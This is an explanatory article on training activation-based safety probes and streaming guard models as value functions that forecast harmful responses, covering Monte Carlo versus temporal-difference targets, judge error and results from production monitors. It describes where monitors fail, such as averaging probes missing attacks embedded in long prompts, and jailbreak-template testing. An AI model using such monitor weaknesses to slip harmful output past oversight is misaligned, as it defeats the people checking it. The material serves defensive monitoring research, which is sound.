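# Should safety probes be trained as value functions with temporal-difference targets?

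## What a safety probe is, and when it is a value function

A safety probe is a small model, usually linear, that takes a large language model's internal activations as input and returns a score for something relevant to safety, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Developers use such probes as monitors because the language model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Most safety probes classify existing text, but a probe can also estimate, from the prompt and the response so far, how likely the finished response is to be harmful. This kind of forecast is called a value function in reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn good sequences of decisions. The two basic ways to train a value function are on observed outcomes (Monte Carlo) and on its own later predictions (temporal difference), and it is not obvious which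 suits a safety probe better.

### From activations to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a vector for that token, typically of several thousand numbers. These vectors are the model's activations. The activations at a given token depend on the text up to that point but not on later text, so they can serve as a summary of the conversation so far.

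A linear probe takes the activation vector h from one chosen layer, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, and adds up the results together with a constant, the bias:

score = w · h + b

If the output should be a probability, the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts the score z to a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes about 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes about 0.12. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a popular way to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

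To fit the weights, a researcher collects texts with known labels, records the activations, and runs logistic regression, which adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as well as a linear rule can. The language model stays frozen. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares this with a method that needs no optimisation, which averages the activations of examples that show a behaviour, subtracts the average of those that do not, and uses the difference as w. The resulting score can rank texts, but it is not a probability, so it would need rescaling before it could be used to estimate expected harm.

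The choice of layer and pooling method also matters in practice. Pooling combines the many tokens of a text into a single score by averaging them, taking the last one or the maximum, or learning which tokens to weight most heavily. Bajwa and Poesio tested probes for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations on one 8-billion-parameter model and found that the best layer and pooling method depended on the behaviour and the data.

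### Probes as monitors in 2026

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that screen prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for cyber-offensive requests. Its findings informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. The probes in the paper use activations from a layer halfway through the model and were trained on 3,175 labelled examples. When a probe's output exceeds a threshold, the system can step in instead of continuing the response. Attacks are rare in real traffic, so the team weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks when setting the threshold.

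In one test by Kramár and colleagues, the plain linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, missed 99% of attacks embedded in very long prompts, because a short harmful request barely changes the average. A nonlinear probe that takes the highest score over any ten-token window missed 3%. They also built cascades in which a probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the uncertain ones. One such cascade had a lower test error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the inference cost, though the error bars were wide.

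Anthropic uses a similar arrangement. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a linear probe that monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The researchers estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

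A probe alone is imprecise, which is one reason for the second stage. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

### Detecting harm and forecasting it

The Gemini probes examine inputs, so a label such as "this prompt asks for an attack" describes text the probe has already processed. Kramár and colleagues did not study whether a probe could flag a response partway through. Anthropic's probe scores every token while the model is still writing, but its training labels describe the whole exchange, which raises the question of what the score should be early in the response.

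Cunningham and colleagues consider two exchanges that share the same harmless opening. One turns harmful and is labelled 1, while the other stays harmless and is labelled 0. A standard loss function pushes the probe's score towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening. They treat this as an error, because the opening contains nothing harmful, and they change the loss so that each token's weight grows exponentially with the probe's score. Low-scoring tokens then hardly count, so the probe can score the opening near 0 with little penalty.

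This fix makes sense for a detector, but 0.5 was already the correct output for a forecaster, since half of the exchanges that begin this way end in harm. Even when the architecture and labels are the same, the loss alone can determine which quantity the probe learns.

A detector is a sensible choice for a deployed monitor because one flag blocks everything after it, so flagging a harmless opening can deny an innocent user the entire answer. The advantage of forecasting is that the system can redirect a response that is heading towards harm, or run a check that uses more compute, before the harmful text exists.

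Forecasting only works if the activations carry information about text the model has not yet written. There is decent evidence that they do, at least in models that reason at length before they answer. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) trained linear probes on activations from the reasoning to predict whether the final response would be safe. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the probe reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 69, compared with 52 for GPT-4.1-nano given the reasoning text. After 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could predict the safety of a response that came up to 50 sentences later.

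Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, apply the idea to whole conversations, using a linear probe to predict the harm scores of later turns. They observe that earlier probes mostly classify the current state, and call theirs "a value function rather than a detector".

### Text generation as a decision process

To state exactly what a forecasting probe should output, one needs a formal picture of text generation. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, supply one. The state is the prefix: the prompt plus the part of the response written so far. At each step the model picks a next token, which extends the prefix by one, and the process moves to the new prefix with exactly the probability that the model assigned to that token. When the response is complete, a harm judge J, which may be a person or another model, scores it 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is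 not. (Finer scores are possible, as are discounts for harm that lies further off.)

Reinforcement learning adds the notion of a policy, written π, which is the rule that generates the continuation. For a language model the policy includes the sampling settings, such as how much randomness they allow, and any intervention by a filter or a monitor. The value of a prefix s is then the expected harm score of the response that the policy goes on to produce:

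V(s) = E[ J(finished response) | s, π ]

If the judge outputs only 0 or 1, V(s) is the probability that the response turns out harmful, and a linear probe with a sigmoid, σ(w · h(s) + b), can estimate it. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) defines value the same way for reasoning problems, with a correct answer in place of a harmful response.

In this definition, a prefix's value depends on the policy that continues from it. To make their training labels, Chan and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence, had the model answer from there, and judged the answer. Each label therefore describes a model that stops reasoning at the cut. Under its ordinary policy, the same model would have kept reasoning and might have answered differently, so a prefix can have two correct values, one for each policy.

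Sampling is a direct way to measure a value. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) uses essentially this measurement, which is the share of refusals among N responses sampled from the same stretch of reasoning. If every refusal counts as harmless and everything else as harmful, the value is one minus that share. Calculating the value exactly is infeasible because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even an eight-token continuation can take about 4 × 10^37 forms. A probe is attractive because it replaces the sampling with one small calculation per prefix.

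### The consistency condition

Values at neighbouring prefixes constrain each other. Suppose the model is at prefix s and writes one more token y. The average outcome from s must equal the average outcome from each longer prefix s + y, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose y:

V(s) = Σ π(y | s) · E[ J | s + y, π ] = Σ π(y | s) · V(s + y)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The first step is the law of total expectation, and the second just applies the definition of V to the longer prefix. Once the response is finished nothing remains to average over, and V equals the judge's score. So the value now is the average of the value one step later. This is the simplest form of what reinforcement learning calls the Bellman equation. Kapoor and colleagues use it as a method of calculation: they keep only the most probable tokens at each step, judge the ends of the resulting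 tree, and average backwards until they reach the prompt.

A small example shows the condition at work. From prompt A, a model writes one of two openings, B or C, with probability 0.5 each. Harm follows B with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.1. Then

V(A) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

Suppose neither opening contains anything harmful yet. A perfect detector returns 0 at A, B and C, while a perfect forecaster returns 0.45, 0.8 and 0.1. The forecaster's 0.45 never matches the outcome of a single response, which is always 0 or 1. One harmless response from A does not show that A is safe, because 55% of responses from A are harmless. If a filter blocks B, so that the model always continues with C, V(A) falls to 0.1 even though the prompt has not changed.

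The condition also limits how much a value can fluctuate. Since V changes by zero on average at each step, the expected squared changes over a whole response add up to V(1 − V) at the starting point, which is at most 0.25. In the example, the step from A to B or C contributes 0.35² = 0.1225, and the step from there to the outcome contributes 0.125 on average. The total is 0.2475, which equals 0.45 × 0.55.

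*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) ran nonlinear probes at every token of seven models' reasoning to forecast whether the final response would be harmful. The scores of probes that read only the latest token moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. A true value function with moves of that size would use up its allowance within about four tokens. Reasoning traces are far longer than that, so most of the movement must be error. Pooling over all the tokens so far made the scores much steadier and raised the average AUROC, the probability that a harmful case scores above a harmless one, from 72% to more than 91%.

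The two ways of training a value function correspond to the two sides of the consistency condition. Monte Carlo training fits the probe's estimate at A to the judged outcomes of completed responses, which are zeros and ones that average 0.45. Temporal-difference training fits it to the probe's own estimates at B and C, which average 0.45 only if those estimates are right. A monitor that must act before harm appears depends on its scores at early prefixes like A. At these prefixes, a single outcome is a very noisy estimate of the value, and errors in the later estimates can enter the temporal-difference target.

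## Choosing what the probe should predict

A comparison of Monte Carlo and temporal-difference targets is fair only if both estimate the same quantity. Defining "expected harm" requires specifying which harm counts, who writes the rest of the text, and how much text makes up one step. Under some of these choices, the simple one-step equation that temporal-difference training depends on does not hold.

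### Which harm counts

Take a conversation in which a judge scores the model's four turns 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.3. The model starts out harmless, gives a seriously harmful answer in the third turn and partly backs away from it in the fourth. If the conversation could go no other way, a perfect probe would output the following values after each turn, depending on the definition of the outcome:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
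|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score for the turn | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Final score | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Worst score from this turn on | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Discounted sum (γ = 0.9) | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 0.30 |

The final score works well when the judge reads one finished response as a whole, because harmful text anywhere in the response counts. When the judge scores each turn separately, the final score credits the model for backing away after the user already has the harmful answer. The worst score across turns avoids this, but it treats one bad turn the same as ten.

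Jao and Lampinen use the discounted sum. It adds up the current and later scores, and shrinks each one by a factor γ for every turn of delay:

V_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

With γ = 0.9, the value at the third turn is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.17, and at the first it is 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.729 × 0.3 ≈ 0.95. A value of 1.17 cannot be a probability, and a probe that ends in a sigmoid cannot output it, so Jao and Lampinen fit a plain linear score with squared error. The discounted sum also grows with conversation length, so ten turns that score only 0.2 each add up to 1.30. Multiplying by 1 − γ keeps the result between 0 and 1, but makes it a weighted average of severity rather than a probability. Because the sum includes the current turn, 0.9 of the 1.17 comes from harm the model has already done.

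A discount of 0.9 has the same effect on the expected total as a 10% chance that the conversation ends after each turn. That is a reasonable assumption if users often leave. But discounting lowers an early-warning monitor's scores most at early prefixes, where a warning would be most useful.

The final score obeys the consistency condition, and the discounted sum obeys a similar one-step equation, in which the value now is the current score plus γ times the average value one step later. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) explains that the expected worst score has no such equation when outcomes are random. Suppose the current turn scores 0.5, and the last turn will score either 0.9 or 0 with equal probability. The worst score is then either 0.9 or 0.5, which averages 0.7. The obvious one-step rule takes the larger of the current score (0.5) and the expected later score (0.45),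 so it returns 0.5. This rule gives only a lower bound on the expected worst score. Veviurko and colleagues propose giving the value function the worst score so far as an extra input, but a deployed probe would not have that number unless a judge scored every turn.

A yes-or-no judge removes the difficulty. If the outcome is whether any turn is harmful, the value is 1 once a harmful turn occurs, and until then it is the average of the possible values one step later. This seems the most natural target for a monitor that should prevent any serious harm, and it works with both training methods. However, all harmful turns then count as equally severe.

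### Working backwards through a tree

When the tree of possible continuations is small, the one-step equation is enough to calculate the value exactly. Suppose a model's reply to a harmful request starts with "Sorry" with probability 0.90 and with "Sure" with probability 0.08, and the calculation ignores all other openings. After "Sorry", the next step leads to a harmless ending with probability 0.95 and a harmful one with probability 0.04. After "Sure", the figures are 0.20 and 0.70. The judge scores the endings 0 or 1, and the calculation moves back towards the prompt:

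V(Sorry) = 0.95 × 0 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.04

V(Sure) = 0.20 × 0 + 0.70 × 1 = 0.70

V(prompt) = 0.90 × 0.04 + 0.08 × 0.70 = 0.092

A test that always picks the most probable token would produce a refusal and detect no harm. The ignored branches have a total probability of 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.037. Kapoor and colleagues assign this kind of leftover probability to an "unknown" outcome instead of spreading it over the branches they keep, so the result is a lower bound. In the example, the true value lies between 0.092 and 0.129.

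They ran the calculation on 100 harmful requests and four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. None of the models gave a harmful response when it always picked the most probable token, yet the probability of reaching a harmful continuation ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B. To check these probabilities against full responses, they combined 30 of the requests with 18 jailbreak templates, sampled 100 responses to each combination and had a different judge score them. The rank correlation between the calculated probability and the share of harmful responses was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model. The calculated probability clearly helps identify risky prompts, but it leaves much of the variation in harmful responses unexplained.

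Part of the reason is probably that the tree was heavily pruned. It kept at most two tokens per step and stopped after eight tokens, which allows at most 256 endings. If the two most likely tokens cover 80% of the probability at each step, the full tree covers only 17% (0.8^8). The judge also has to score an eight-token fragment, which is often just the opening of an answer, so it has to do some of the forecasting.

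The same weakness showed up when Kapoor and colleagues used the tree values to search for jailbreaks. The values guided the search well. But when the researchers also used them to choose which candidate attack to submit, the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B was 24%, compared with 58% when a judge of full responses chose from the same candidates.

### Whose continuations

For a probe that monitors one model, the obvious policy is that model as deployed, including any interventions. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) instead average over continuations from four models to train StreamGuard, a monitor that reads text rather than activations. A mixture makes sense for a monitor that has to work with many models, because it depends less on any one model's habits.

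Averaging over several models makes less sense for a probe tied to a single model. On the requests that Kapoor and colleagues tested, an equal mixture of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B would have a value of about 0.107, which is half the correct value for Mistral and more than 50 times the correct value for Llama. The choice of model that generates the continuations also affects the trained monitor. StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of unsafe responses in time when Kavumba and colleagues took all continuations from a small Llama model, and 85.9% when they used a small Qwen model.

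In a conversation, the user writes part of the continuation too, so the definition needs an assumption about what the user will do. Jao and Lampinen compare two rules for passing values back from later turns to earlier ones, which reinforcement learning calls backups:

- **Average backup:** V(s) = r(s) + γ × the average value over the user's possible next turns
- **Maximum backup:** V(s) = r(s) + γ × the value after the user's most harmful next turn

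Both rules average over the model's possible replies to a given user turn. Suppose the current score is 0, γ is 0.9, and the user is equally likely to send a message that leads to a value of 0.1 or one that leads to 0.7. The average backup, which describes a typical user, gives 0.36. The maximum backup gives 0.63 and describes an attacker who knows what works. If the attacker has enough messages to choose from, nearly every prefix has some dangerous follow-up, so the maximum is high for nearly all prefixes and no longer distinguishes them.

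Estimating the maximum from samples also introduces error. Jao and Lampinen take the maximum over next turns that each have only one sampled reply, so it reflects chance variation in the replies as well as how effective the messages are. Suppose two messages each lead to harm half the time. The correct maximum is 0.5, but at least one of the two sampled replies will be harmful 75% of the time. In their experiments, backing up the maximum and backing up the average performed about equally well on all but the smallest model. One explanation they offer is that each point in the conversation had only two candidate messages, so the average and the maximum could not differ much.

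### Tokens, sentences or turns

If the outcome is the undiscounted score of the finished response, the step size does not change the value of a given prefix. It determines where the probe makes predictions and how far apart they are. In a response of 400 tokens and 20 sentences, one-step targets connect the predictions in a chain of 400 links if each step is a token, or 20 if each step is a sentence.

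The same discount factor gives different values depending on whether a step is a token or a turn. A discount of 0.9 per turn is mild, but 0.9 per token would multiply harm 100 tokens ahead by less than 0.00003. If turns are 200 tokens long, 0.9 per turn is equivalent to about 0.9995 per token.

Token-level predictions allow the fastest intervention, but a single token rarely changes the meaning of a text much, so people find it hard to agree on which one made a response harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open safety classifiers, describes a test set whose annotators were asked to mark the first harmful sentence instead, because agreement on tokens was low.

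Checking each sentence as it arrives is a workable compromise. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that does this. Across five benchmarks, it caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences, with false alarms on 7.4% of safe ones. However, the user may have read a complete harmful sentence before the monitor flags it.

Scoring once per turn suits a system that steers a whole conversation, as in the audits of Jao and Lampinen. Their probe averages activations over the user's message and the model's reply, so its score arrives too late to stop that reply. A monitor that has to interrupt a response realistically needs to score each token or sentence.

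### Forecasting or marking the boundary

Many monitors that run during generation predict only whether the text so far is already unsafe, which is simpler than predicting V. Their training labels are 0 for every prefix before the first unsafe one and 1 for that prefix and all later ones.

Labelling for Qwen3Guard-Stream, the version of Qwen3Guard that scores each token, starts with a forecast. For each prefix of an unsafe response, several language models write continuations, and a classifier judges the completed responses. If at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial, the prefix goes to a larger model, which judges only the text so far and is told not to guess what follows. The boundary between safe and unsafe is the first prefix that fails both checks. The developers therefore estimate V at every prefix but reduce it to a yes or no, so a prefix gets the same label whether 80% or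 1% of its continuations are judged unsafe or controversial.

Kavumba and colleagues illustrate the difference with the opening "To build a bomb, first you must". A boundary detector can correctly label it safe because it contains no instructions yet, but a forecaster should give it a high risk score if the model usually goes on to provide them. In a less clear-cut example from *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), the start of a sentence about synthesising a compound may lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. A forecaster can express that uncertainty in its score before there is any harmful content for a boundary detector to flag.

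Waiting until harm appears in the text gives no early warning, but it has some advantages over forecasting. Whether a text is already harmful does not depend on which model continues it, so boundary labels can stay valid when the model changes. The operator can also point to the passage that triggered the alarm. A forecaster trained to predict the final turn's score can even miss harm that has already happened.

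Existing data make it hard to tell how well either approach handles harm that starts late. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* finds that in 86% of 813 unsafe responses, the first token the monitor flagged was in the sentence that annotators had marked. Kavumba and colleagues note that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of these responses. A monitor that flagged the opening of every response would therefore score higher on this measure, which doesn't count false alarms because the set contains no safe responses.

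Lenin and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their training data, where 98% of unsafe responses were harmful from the first token. The resulting monitor had mostly learned to judge the prompt. When they gave it a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt, it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of cases. They then trained a copy on 106,043 new responses that paired safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. About half of the unsafe answers began harmlessly. Averaging the copy's weights with the original's raised the mean F1 score on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6.

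A forecasting probe needs this kind of data just as much. It should rely on the prompt at the first token, when it has no other information, but its score should then change as the model writes the response.

### How judge error enters the target

All of these targets rest on a judge's verdicts, and the verdicts are often wrong. The judges behind the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, which was the best balance among the candidates tested. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for the effect on a measured rate. Applied to V, it is

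measured V = (1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true V

where q₁ is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and q₀ is the share of harmless responses that it passes. With the MLCommons figures, measured V = 0.379 + 0.457 × true V. A prefix that never leads to harm gets 0.38, and one that always does gets 0.84.

Temporal-difference training cannot correct the judge's errors. In the earlier example, prompt A led to openings B and C with equal probability, and the true values were 0.45 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.1 for C. With the faulty judge, they become 0.58, 0.74 and 0.42. The value at A is still the average of the values at B and C, so the consistency condition still holds. It holds for any judge, so a probe can satisfy it perfectly and still be wrong about harm.

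The judge's error rates vary by topic, so the probe can rank prefixes in the wrong order. Uniform error rates would preserve the ranking. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are better at recognising explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A harmless prefix on a topic with the MLCommons error rates would get 0.38, which is higher than the 0.32 that a prefix with a true value of 0.3 would get on a topic where the judge errs 5% of the time in each direction.

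Jailbreak attempts are especially hard to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 responses to harmful requests, most of them produced under attack, that one automated judge had marked as harmful. Human labellers found only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other automated judges matched the human labels little better than chance on average. Responses that one judge has already mislabelled are harder to judge than ordinary traffic, so these figures overstate the usual error rate. But a safety probe needs training examples of successful attacks, and a developer who collects them with an automated judge will gather many of these false alarms.

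The choice of outcome affects how much the judge's errors distort the target. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, the average over ten safe continuations is about 0.05, but in 40% of cases the maximum is 1. Discounted sums also accumulate errors. In a conversation of 12 harmless turns, a mistaken score of 0.05 per turn adds up to 0.36 at the first turn. For both reasons, the average of yes-or-no outcomes is preferable unless the application requires something else.

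Some disagreement comes from different standards rather than mistakes. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" category between safe and unsafe. On one benchmark, one of its models had an F1 score of 90.9 when controversial prompts were counted as unsafe and 75.3 when they were counted as safe. On another benchmark, the scores were 67.9 and 80.2, respectively. A developer has to decide which standard the judge should apply before measuring its accuracy.

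Developers can correct for a judge's error rates if those rates are constant. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates q₀ and q₁ from a set of responses with human labels and then solves the formula for the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small, because the correction divides by that number. With the MLCommons figures, correcting each verdict gives a training label of 1.36 for harmful and −0.83 for harmless. These labels are right on average, but their variance is almost five times that of the uncorrected labels. Developers can instead correct the probe's output after training, but this multiplies any error in the output by about 2.2.

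## Training on judged outcomes: Monte Carlo labels

In Monte Carlo training, all labels come from the judge's scores of finished responses, not from the probe's own predictions. There are two ways to produce these labels, and one takes much more compute than the other.

To make copied labels, a developer

1. samples a complete response from the model,
2. has the harm judge score it, and
3. gives that score to every prefix of the response.

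To label a prefix with fresh continuations, a developer

1. has the model continue from that prefix M separate times,
2. has the judge score each of the M finished responses, and
3. uses the average score as the label for that prefix only.

Either way, the developer then fits the probe with cross-entropy or squared error. Copying the label is the M = 1 case, where the original response is the only continuation.

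### Noise and cost

If the judge outputs 0 or 1 and a prefix leads to harm with probability p, the average over M independent continuations equals p in expectation and has variance

p(1 − p) / M

Prompt A from the earlier example leads to harm with probability 0.45. The standard deviation of its label is 0.50 with one continuation and 0.12 with 16. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 99 continuations.

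The noise is usually worst at the start of a response, where a forecast would be most useful. With one continuation, the variance at A is about twice the average variance one step later, after openings B and C.

Another problem is that most labels are 0 when harm is rare. If a prefix leads to harm 1% of the time, all 16 continuations are harmless in 85% of cases, making the label 0. At 0.1%, the label is 0 in 98% of cases. A single label therefore does little to show which prefix is ten times as dangerous, so the probe has to learn the difference from many similar prefixes.

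Fresh continuations also take much more compute. Suppose every response is 300 tokens long. With copied labels, labeling all 300 prefixes takes 300 generated tokens and one verdict from the judge. With 16 fresh continuations at every token, the model generates about 718,000 tokens and the judge scores about 4,800 responses. The same number of tokens would produce almost 2,400 complete responses with copied labels.

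Fitting a probe averages out much of the label noise, so each label does not need to be accurate. In linear regression on N unrelated prefixes with M continuations each, label noise adds variance to the weights roughly in proportion to 1/(N × M). Using 16,000 prefixes with one continuation each therefore adds about as much variance as using 1,000 prefixes with 16, and it covers more kinds of text. If the only aim is to train the probe, a fixed budget is usually better spent on more responses than on more continuations per prefix. Fresh continuations are more useful for checking a finished probe, or when the available responses do not represent what the model would write.

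### Copied labels in Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used copied labels to train a monitor for Claude's responses. The monitor is a separate language model with an added linear output, which they call a value head. After every token, the head predicts whether the complete response will be harmful. If y is the label of the whole response and v_t is the head's output after t tokens, the training loss is

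loss = Σ cross-entropy(y, v_t) + c × next-token loss

where the sum runs over all tokens. The second term keeps the model good at predicting text, which helps to prevent overfitting, and c sets its weight. With this loss, the best possible v_t is the expected label given the prefix, so the head does estimate a value function for the data it trains on.

Over the first three quarters of training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace v_t in the loss with the highest output so far in the response. They do this because a monitor cannot take back a decision to stop a response, so in practice only the highest score matters. They found that this improves performance, but that using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects the weights.

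A running maximum can never fall, so it cannot track a value that does. In the example, the value is 0.45 at A and drops to 0.1 if the model continues with C. The running-maximum loss on these two steps is lowest when the head outputs 0.33 at both, which is too low at A and too high at C for a forecaster.

These monitors work well as part of a complete system. With classifiers on both the input and the output, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, up from 14% without them. Anthropic has since used the same method of generating synthetic data to train linear probes on activations.

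The later probes of Cunningham and colleagues are also trained on copied labels, but with the weighted loss described earlier, which lets harmless openings score near 0. They compared this loss with the ordinary one, each with and without smoothing the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens. Probes with the ordinary loss and no smoothing missed the most attacks, and those with the weighted loss and smoothing missed the fewest. This is good evidence for using the weighted loss in a detector, but it does not show which loss gives better forecasts, because the comparison was based only on how many harmful exchanges each probe flagged at any point.

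Cunningham and colleagues also tried replacing the yes-or-no labels with probabilities from a larger classifier, and found similar performance. These soft labels can represent the judge's uncertainty about a finished exchange, but they do not remove the noise in a forecast, which comes mostly from which continuation the model happened to write.

### Harmful labels on harmless openings

Kavumba and colleagues object that copied labels mark generic openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever the rest of the response is harmful. This is true of individual labels, but the probe learns from many labels together.

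Suppose 1,000 responses to a prompt begin with "The", and 30 of them turn out harmful. Copying gives this prefix 30 labels of 1 and 970 labels of 0. If the probe outputs v, its average cross-entropy at the prefix is

−0.03 log v − 0.97 log(1 − v)

which is smallest at v = 0.03. Squared error has its minimum at the same point. Fresh continuations from "The" would also average 0.03. With enough responses, both procedures therefore lead to the same value, and the disadvantage of copied labels is extra noise.

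This argument requires the responses to be a fair sample of what the model writes. Developers often break that condition by balancing their data. If 2% of responses to a prompt are harmful, and a developer keeps all of them plus an equal number of harmless ones, copied labels give the prompt a value of 0.5. Fresh continuations would still give about 0.02, because the label at a prefix does not depend on how the developer chose that prefix. Giving each harmless response a weight of 49 would also fix the problem, but the developer would need to know the original proportions.

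Sharma and colleagues' synthetic data have this limitation. They used a model without harmlessness training to write both harmful and harmless responses to each query. The average label for an opening that several responses share therefore depends on how many of each kind they generated, and it does not estimate how often Claude would go on to write something harmful.

Weighting responses by length can cause a similar error. Suppose an opening leads equally often to a 300-token harmful answer and a 20-token refusal. If the loss sums over all tokens, both responses count equally at the opening, and the best fit there is 0.5. If the loss instead averages over the tokens of each response, the harmful label gets weight 1/300 and the harmless one 1/20, so the best fit is 0.06. Sharma and colleagues sum over all tokens. Kavumba and colleagues average within each response, but this does not bias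 their targets, because each label is already an average over fresh continuations.

So the objection does not hold for copied labels in general, but it does apply to many of the datasets people use them with. Kavumba and colleagues did not test it directly, because they never trained a version of their monitor on copied labels.

### Many tokens but only one outcome

With copied labels, 1,000 responses of 300 tokens yield 300,000 labelled prefixes but still only 1,000 outcomes. If 45% of the responses are harmful, the standard error of that percentage is 1.6 points. Treating the 300,000 labels as independent would give 0.09 points, which is 17 times too small.

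The additional prefixes help somewhat, because the probe needs examples from the middle and end of responses as well as from the beginning. But neighbouring prefixes have similar activations and always share a label, so each one adds little information beyond the previous one.

Monte Carlo labels can also make overfitting worse. A linear probe with 4,000 weights can fit almost any set of labels for 1,000 responses if the tokens in each response share a feature, such as a topic, that distinguishes them from tokens in other responses. The probe may then learn which topics happened to end badly in the training data. Repeating each outcome 300 times makes such coincidences look much better supported than they are.

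The developers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, ran into this problem with their value network, which predicts the winner from a board position. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), training on complete games led the network to memorise them, because successive positions are so similar. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the developers solved this by generating 30 million games and using one position from each. A game of Go has about 200 positions, so 150,000 games would have supplied the same number of positions.

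Generating and judging a language model's response takes more resources than a computer game of Go, so keeping only one prefix per response is probably too wasteful. A reasonable compromise is to use a few widely spaced prefixes from each. The test set should contain different prompts from the training set. If a developer assigns individual tokens to the two sets at random, nearly identical prefixes with the same label end up in both, and the probe looks much better than it is.

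### StreamGuard: 16 continuations per prefix

Kavumba and colleagues used fresh continuations on a large scale to train their monitor, StreamGuard. They fine-tuned all the weights of a separate guard model and added a linear output that scores every prefix. In most experiments, the guard was a Llama 3 model with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Training a linear probe adjusts far fewer weights, so the same labels may have a different effect on it.

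The prompts and responses came from the training sets of four public safety datasets. For each labelled prefix of a response to an unsafe prompt, four models (two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5) wrote four continuations apiece. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard classifier scored the 16 completed responses, and the average score became the prefix's label. The final token kept the dataset's own label. To save money, the researchers labelled long responses densely at the beginning and more sparsely later.

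They compared StreamGuard with the boundary detector Qwen3Guard-Stream. Both models in this table have 8 billion parameters:

| | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on prompts | 88.2 | 86.7 |
| F1 on responses | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| Unsafe responses flagged in time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Unsafe responses never flagged | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| False alarms on safe responses | 4.5% | 4.6% |

"In time" means by the end of the sentence that annotators marked as unsafe. The false alarms come from a set of safe responses that share much of their vocabulary with unsafe requests.

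StreamGuard does better on every row, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to forecasting, because the two monitors have different base models and training data. StreamGuard also leads by 1.5 F1 points on prompts, where the monitor sees the full text and has nothing to forecast. That suggests that the data or the base model accounts for a good part of the gain. At the next size down, the 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard matched the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream on responses but had more false alarms (6.0% compared with 4.9%).

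The experiments that changed only the labels are more informative. In one set, Kavumba and colleagues combined the scores of the 16 continuations in different ways:

| Label | F1 on responses | Flagged in time | Never flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 81.9 | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Median | 81.2 | 90.1% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Maximum | 79.0 | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Minimum | 80.9 | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

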